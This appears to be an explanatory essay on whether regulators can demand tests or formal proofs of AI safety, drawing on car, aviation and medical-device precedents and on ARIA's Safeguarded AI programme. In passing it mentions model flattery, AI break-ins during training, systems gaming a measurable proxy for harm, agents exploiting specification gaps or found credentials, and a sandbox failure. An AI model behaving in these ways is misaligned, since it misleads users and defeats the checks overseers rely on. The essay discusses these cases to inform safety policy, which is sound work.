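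GPT-4o's flattery supports this view, since OpenAI's tests missed it and users noticed within days. The break-ins of 2026 count against it, because they happened during tests and training, and a regulator who watched only released products would have seen them too late or not at all. Observation also works poorly for harm that nobody can undo. Stoica's own comparison allows for this, because societies require surgeons and drivers to show that they are competent without waiting for an accident. Stoica also co-founded Arena, which evaluates AI models, and so may have a commercial interest in continuous evaluation.

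*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) raises a more technical objection to pre-release tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because physics explains how the forces change. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how a neural network will respond to inputs that weren't tested. Suppose a regulator tests a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests, and every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing whenever it hears "help", and then answer a child who asks how to build a bomb without using that word.

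If the test requests are a random sample of real ones, the 3/*n* rule gives a limit on the failure rate without any theory of how the model works. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a benchmark of any size can't show how a model will behave in future. But the sample soon stops being representative, because children find new requests and attackers look for unusual ones. Crash tests have a milder version of this problem. In 2012, American insurers introduced a test in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. Most of the luxury cars they tried did badly, although such cars had done well in the older tests.

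For high-risk uses, Stanovsky and colleagues would require a person to approve the system's decisions. This is practical when a judge reads one recommendation at a time, but much less so when an agent takes thousands of small steps, so developers have turned to automatic monitors. A regulator who accepts Stanovsky's argument could still require tests to catch known faults before release and monitoring to catch the rest.

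### Driverless cars after two accidents

Regulators of automated driving already combine the two approaches, and two American accidents show why. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact and then waited another second, because Uber had programmed a delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

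Uber intended the delay, so a proof that the software matched its design would have confirmed the delay as correct. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and relied on an operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB put much of the blame on Uber's poor safety management. It recommended that the company adopt a full safety management system and that federal regulators require developers to submit safety assessments. Regulators left the assessments voluntary, but in 2021 they ordered companies to report crashes, which helps regulators observe the cars in use more than approve them in advance.

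In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its rule to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but it is very dangerous when someone is under the car. A proof that the taxi always pulls over after a side impact would not have prevented this.

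California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars and later admitted filing a federal crash report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. No test of the software would have revealed that the report was misleading, so regulators also need access to a company's records and employees.

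The draft UN regulation on automated driving combines several kinds of evidence. A manufacturer would have to:

- pass an audit of its safety management system
- present a safety case for the driving system
- let the authorities confirm the claims with tests on tracks and public roads
- monitor the cars in service and report safety problems

Each part makes up for a weakness in another. The Cruise taxi's makers could have left the possibility of a trapped pedestrian out of their safety case, and testers might have missed it too, but a report of the first such accident would have alerted every approval authority using the regulation. An audit makes the company more likely to send an honest report. The regulation doesn't require formal verification, but a manufacturer could use a proof as evidence in its safety case.

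The UN's working group on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. New UN vehicle regulations normally enter into force about six months or more after adoption, so manufacturers have hardly any experience with this one. The regulation would bind only countries that apply it. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own cars.

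### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about formal methods. Existing aircraft software rules rely on engineers tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can trace a given number to a requirement. In its 2024 guidance for machine learning, EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the result works on new data. It lists formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model is stable. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI and put the draft out for comment.

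EASA had already tried formal methods with the aerospace company Collins. Their 2023 study used a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last from sensor readings. The engineers could state some properties precisely, including that a small change in the readings should change the estimate only slightly (stability), and that the estimate should not rise when the signs of wear increase.

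The stability rule might require that a 1% change in any reading move the estimate by at most five hours (both numbers are invented). A tester can try many pairs of readings, while a verification tool tries to show that no pair within the permitted range breaks the rule. If a pair does break it, the tool may return that pair as a counterexample, which the engineers can use to improve the training.

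A network that always answers "100 hours" would satisfy both rules, however worn the bearing was. So engineers still have to compare the estimates with real bearings, and the proof adds to the tests without replacing all of them. EASA's guidance also assumes that the network stops learning before it enters service. A proof is therefore more useful here than for a model that its developer changes every few weeks, because each change can invalidate the proof.

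An international committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, has been preparing a companion standard on how to develop such systems. For now, formal methods are optional evidence in EASA's guidance, much as they are in DO-333.

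## Whether proof can be required of AI systems

EASA accepts formal methods as evidence about a neural network but does not require them. Some researchers want governments to let powerful AI run only if its developer can prove that it is safe. They expect future systems to be so capable, and their failures so damaging, that a good test record would not be enough.

### Proposals for mandatory proof

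Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most sweeping proposal in *Provably safe systems*. It builds on proof-carrying code, which they trace to George Necula's 1998 thesis. In this scheme, a developer supplies a program with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it is very hard, so the customer doesn't have to trust the developer or the AI that wrote the proof.

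Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into hardware. The law would require makers of powerful chips to ensure that they run only programs that have a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the scheme to drug approval, where a company must satisfy government experts before selling a medicine, except that the chips would enforce the rules automatically. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would have similar restrictions. Their main argument is that even a superintelligent machine cannot prove a false theorem or do something impossible. This is true, but a proof only shows that something is impossible in a model of the machine. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

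That last fact comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a more careful version of the case whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. They want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to bear the burden of showing that those systems are safe. The evidence would have three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
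- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification in that world model

Suppose an AI model chooses insulin doses for a patient (the figures are invented). In the world model, one unit of insulin lowers the patient's blood sugar by 30 to 50 points, and the specification forbids any dose that could take it below 70. At a reading of 180, the verifier accepts two units, because the worst case is 180 − 2 × 50 = 80, and rejects three, because 180 − 3 × 50 = 30. It can do this without examining the neural network that proposed the dose. But its result is only reliable if the world model is right. If the patient has been exercising and each unit now lowers blood sugar by 60 points, the two approved units take it down to 60, which is below the limit, even though the verifier's arithmetic was correct.

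The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a complete proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where a standard set of tests reaches only level 2. They want at least level 8, at which the developer can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) concentrates on ordinary software, where AI now produces code faster than people can check it. Miyazono wants much wider use of specifications and of proofs that programs meet them. Few people can write such proofs, but Miyazono expects AI to make up for the shortage. This prediction has held up better than any other in the debate, as the proofs about Signal and the 123 open-source libraries show.

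### Proof for artificial organs

Medical software is a more modest place to start. *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, a 2026 paper by Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues on software as a medical device, proposes formal verification for artificial hearts, insulin pumps and similar machines. The verification would fit into IEC 62304, the standard manufacturers already follow when developing medical device software, so it wouldn't need a new law.

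An artificial heart's software must sound an alarm when something goes wrong, switch to a backup controller if the main computer fails, and keep the heart pumping as long as it has power from any source. Engineers would write these rules down at the planning stage, along with a register of assumptions. They would then prove that each unit of code meets its part of the specification and check every sequence of events in a simplified model of the design, while still running unit tests. At release, they would list every unproved property in the safety file, and monitors in the device would detect violated assumptions.

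The proposal suits devices that run for months. A timer that counts milliseconds in 32 bits returns to zero after 49.7 days, so a month-long bench test would not show how the pump behaves when that happens. A proof that used the machine's own arithmetic would have to account for the reset.

Malhotra and colleagues begin by promising a check against every possible failure, which overstates what proof can do. They later concede that, as usual, a proof can miss properties nobody stated, rest on false assumptions, or use a simplified model that may not match the software. Several of them work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of verification. Still, an artificial heart's controller is small, its main requirements are easy to state, and a recall may require surgery, so the case for proof is stronger here than for nearly any other use of AI-written code.

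### What can be proved about a neural network

The property that researchers most often try to prove about a neural network is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Let *f*(*x*) be the class that the network assigns to input *x*, such as "stop sign". The network is locally robust at *x* for a distance *ε* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within distance *ε* of *x*.

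For a picture, "within distance *ε*" usually means that no pixel changes by more than *ε*. There are far too many such pictures to test individually, but interval bounds can cover them all at once by replacing each number with a range and carrying the ranges through the network.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, *x*₁ = 6 and *x*₂ = 2. Its middle layer computes *a* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *b* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, replacing any negative result with zero. The score for "stop" is *a* + *b*, the score for "go" is *b* + 1, and the network outputs the option with the higher score.

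| Quantity | Original input | Range for *ε* = 0.4 | Range for *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 6 | 5.6 to 6.4 | 5 to 7 |
| *x*₂ | 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1 to 3 |
| *a* | 4 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 2 to 6 |
| *b* | 8 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 6 to 10 |
| Score for "stop" | 12 | 10.4 to 13.6 | 8 to 16 |
| Score for "go" | 9 | 8.2 to 9.8 | 7 to 11 |

For *ε* = 0.4, the lowest possible score for "stop" is 10.4 and the highest for "go" is 9.8, so "stop" always wins and the proof is complete. For *ε* = 1, the ranges overlap and the method can't decide. The network is still robust there, because the score for "stop" exceeds the score for "go" by *a* − 1, and *a* is at least 2. The method loses this information because it treats the *b* in one score as unrelated to the *b* in the other. The analyser for Ariane's software raised false alarms for the same reason. The answer can change only when *ε* exceeds 1.5. With *x*₁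 = 4.4 and *x*₂ = 3.6, for example, "stop" scores 8.8 and "go" scores 9.

More precise tools track such connections. They also split the problem into cases, according to whether each sum in the middle layers is negative. Thirty sums whose sign is undecided can give more than a billion cases. Good tools avoid most of them, but the number of possible cases is one reason large networks are so hard to verify.

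Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams took part, on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In the latest round, the organisers again ran every tool on standard hardware to compare speed and the size of network it could handle, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One of the largest networks in earlier rounds was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the numbers set during training. A small language model with seven billion parameters is about 50 times as large, and the leading models are much larger still.

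Even if a tool could prove that a model is locally robust, the proof would not show whether the model is honest. Local robustness means that a model gives similar answers to similar inputs, whether or not those answers are true, so a model that told the same lie in response to every similar question would pass. Small changes in wording can also change the meaning of a text completely. "Take the tablets" and "do not take the tablets" differ by two words, but a good model should treat them very differently. Even for pictures, *Science of Safe AI* calls the usual threat models narrow and artificial, since real changes come from rain, fog or somebody altering the scene.

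Proving that a system "does not deceive" would require a definition of what the model believes and a reliable way to read those beliefs from the network. Proving that it "causes no harm" would be harder still, because the same advice can help one person and injure another. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A developer could replace "harm" with something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might then learn to prevent complaints instead of harm.

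### Objections and replies

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that none of the usual reasons for relying on formal verification to make AI safe is sufficient. Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million developers use.

One objection to requiring proof is that neural networks are too big. Existing tools cannot usefully verify even a model with a few billion parameters. Some tools also treat the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact, so they prove something about an idealized network rather than the one that actually runs. Bentley's proof had a similar gap because it assumed ideal integers. The best reply is to leave the network out of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks. Instead, an AI would discover a method, write it as an ordinary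 program and prove the program correct.

Replacing machine learning with provable programs will work for some skills and not for others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda that researchers drew up after a conference in April 2025, gives the example of a physicist who could write down how to steer a rocket but not how to recognise their own mother. Proofs that are easier to produce make replacement practical for more of the skills that people can write down as a program. But Hatfield-Dodds expects ordinary software to remain worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so those would still need some other kind of safety work.

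Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only replaces the task of showing that the AI is safe with the task of showing that the model is accurate, and that developers might do better to spend the time thinking directly about what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also include its own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*.

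By the same formula, with an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% chance of safety. Raising that to 99% takes an error rate of about one in 100,000, and by the 3/*n* rule someone would have to compare the model with reality about 300,000 times without finding an error. Those comparisons are tests, so they raise the usual doubt about whether test conditions resemble use. Stating the assumptions is an advantage because other people can challenge them, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the assumptions true.

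No drone, car or DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, although such a proof would be very valuable to its maker. This is good evidence that nobody knows how to produce one, but weaker evidence than it was in 2024, because until recently even proofs about software alone took years. Now that proofs take less work, it should become clear which guarantees were missing only because of the work involved. The others are missing because the physics, or the people involved, are too hard to model. A developer can allow for unpredictable people by assuming that they might do anything within certain limits, but a car designed to allow for any pedestrian leaping into the road can hardly drive down a busy street.

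A better reply is to ask for much narrower guarantees, and *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes one for laboratories where an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. A filter between the AI and the robots corrects dangerous commands. Suppose a flask must never exceed 100 °C. The safety margin is the number of degrees left below that limit, and the filter never lets it shrink by more than a tenth of its current value per minute. The flask may therefore warm by up to 4 degrees a minute at 60 °C, by 1 degree at 90 °C, and not at all at 100 °C. If the AI commands a rise of 3 degrees a minute, the filter allows it at 60 °C but cuts it to 1 degree a minute at 90 °C. Engineers can prove that the flask stays within the limit whatever the AI commands.

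The proof assumes that the thermometer is accurate and that the heater and cooler can always carry out their commands. Its guarantee would fail if a reaction heated itself faster than the cooler could cool it. It also would not cover the release of a toxic gas unless someone had written a rule about gases. These assumptions are manageable for well-understood equipment, and the engineers of Line 14 in Paris made similar ones about brakes.

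The dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows that the difficulty of a proof depends on how the specification is worded. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that these machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what all of human DNA does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is a much smaller claim, because the machine could check each order against a list. A terrorist could still order something that is not on the list, or split the order between machines, so the rule would make an attack harder but not impossible.

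AI can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise a draft or find cases where two drafts give different results. For the DNA machine, it might produce a slightly altered virus that one draft blocks and another allows. But people still have to decide which draft is right, and they will disagree about a word like "harm".

### The model, its surroundings and the code it writes

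The arguments are easier to judge when a proposed rule specifies what the proof must cover. A rule could require proof about the AI model, the ordinary code that controls what the model can do, or the software that the model writes.

| Subject of the proof | A rule that someone could write today | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed network, such as one that estimates wear in a bearing | A small change in the readings changes the estimate only slightly | A certification authority with specialist staff |
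| Large general-purpose model | None that would establish honesty or harmlessness | Nobody |
| Code around the model | No job produces output more than 35 seconds after a stop order | An auditor with access to the running system |
| Software the model writes | No input below a stated size crashes this program | The customer, with a proof checker and someone to read the specification |

A general duty to prove something about large models would do more harm than good at present. If the law didn't specify the property, developers could choose a trivial one. Hatfield-Dodds mentions that the probabilities a language model gives to possible next words lie between 0 and 1, which would be a valid theorem but irrelevant to safety. Nobody could comply with a law that demanded a proof of harmlessness, so it would amount to a ban. People who want such a ban should argue for it openly.

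The code around the model is much better suited to proof than the model itself. Permissions, sandboxes and shutdown systems are ordinary programs, and what they must do doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The rule to be proved still has to be written carefully. An AI agent that finds a password in a forgotten file would satisfy the rule that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, which Tegmark and Omohundro say is easy to specify. A permission system may also work perfectly while an agent that is allowed to send email uses it to deceive somebody.

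A proof would reduce what an auditor has to examine, but running the proof checker would not replace a visit. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI* that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in front of them. For a sandbox, the auditor would compare the installed program with the proved one and check the network settings, which failed in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

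Proof is easiest to require for software that the model writes, because the customer can check the proof without knowing anything about the model. A buyer could already require it by contract for the part of a program that reads untrusted files, for example. Translating old C programs into a safer language is also suitable, because the old program can serve as much of the specification. The rule should name the components and the properties to be proved, or suppliers will prove whatever is easiest. As Hatfield-Dodds warns, verified software is no substitute for making the AI itself safe. Someone can turn a helpful tool into an agent by writing a short loop that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer.

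The 2025 Singapore agenda makes nearly the same distinction. It lists AI-written code, the software around a model and containment measures as things that formal verification could cover, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) repeats this judgement and adds that such methods are neither common nor practical for those systems. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including some from the leading developers. They finished it in July, before the large AI-written proofs of the autumn, but those proofs were about ordinary code, so they give no reason to change the judgement about models.

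### Safeguarded AI changes course

The British government has put the most public money into these ideas. Its research agency, ARIA, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build international agreement to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which would check each output much as the verifier checked the insulin doses.

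The programme has since changed direction twice. In late 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the task. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general models would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple hoped that developers would also train their models with these tools, because a proof has to cover every case, which makes it harder to cheat on than a set of tests. He is right that proofs are harder to cheat on, but an AI can still exploit a gap in the specification, as happened with the security software written in SPARK.

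In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this proved wrong. Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, wrote in May that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. One early candidate was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send signals over the internet.

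A call that closed in July invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. By September, funding for the builders was open on a rolling basis, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Work on the harder problems also continues, including a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents that act in the world. But the programme that came closest to preparing a requirement for AI models now focuses mainly on tools and ordinary software. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the work on tools is meant to help people write and check these.
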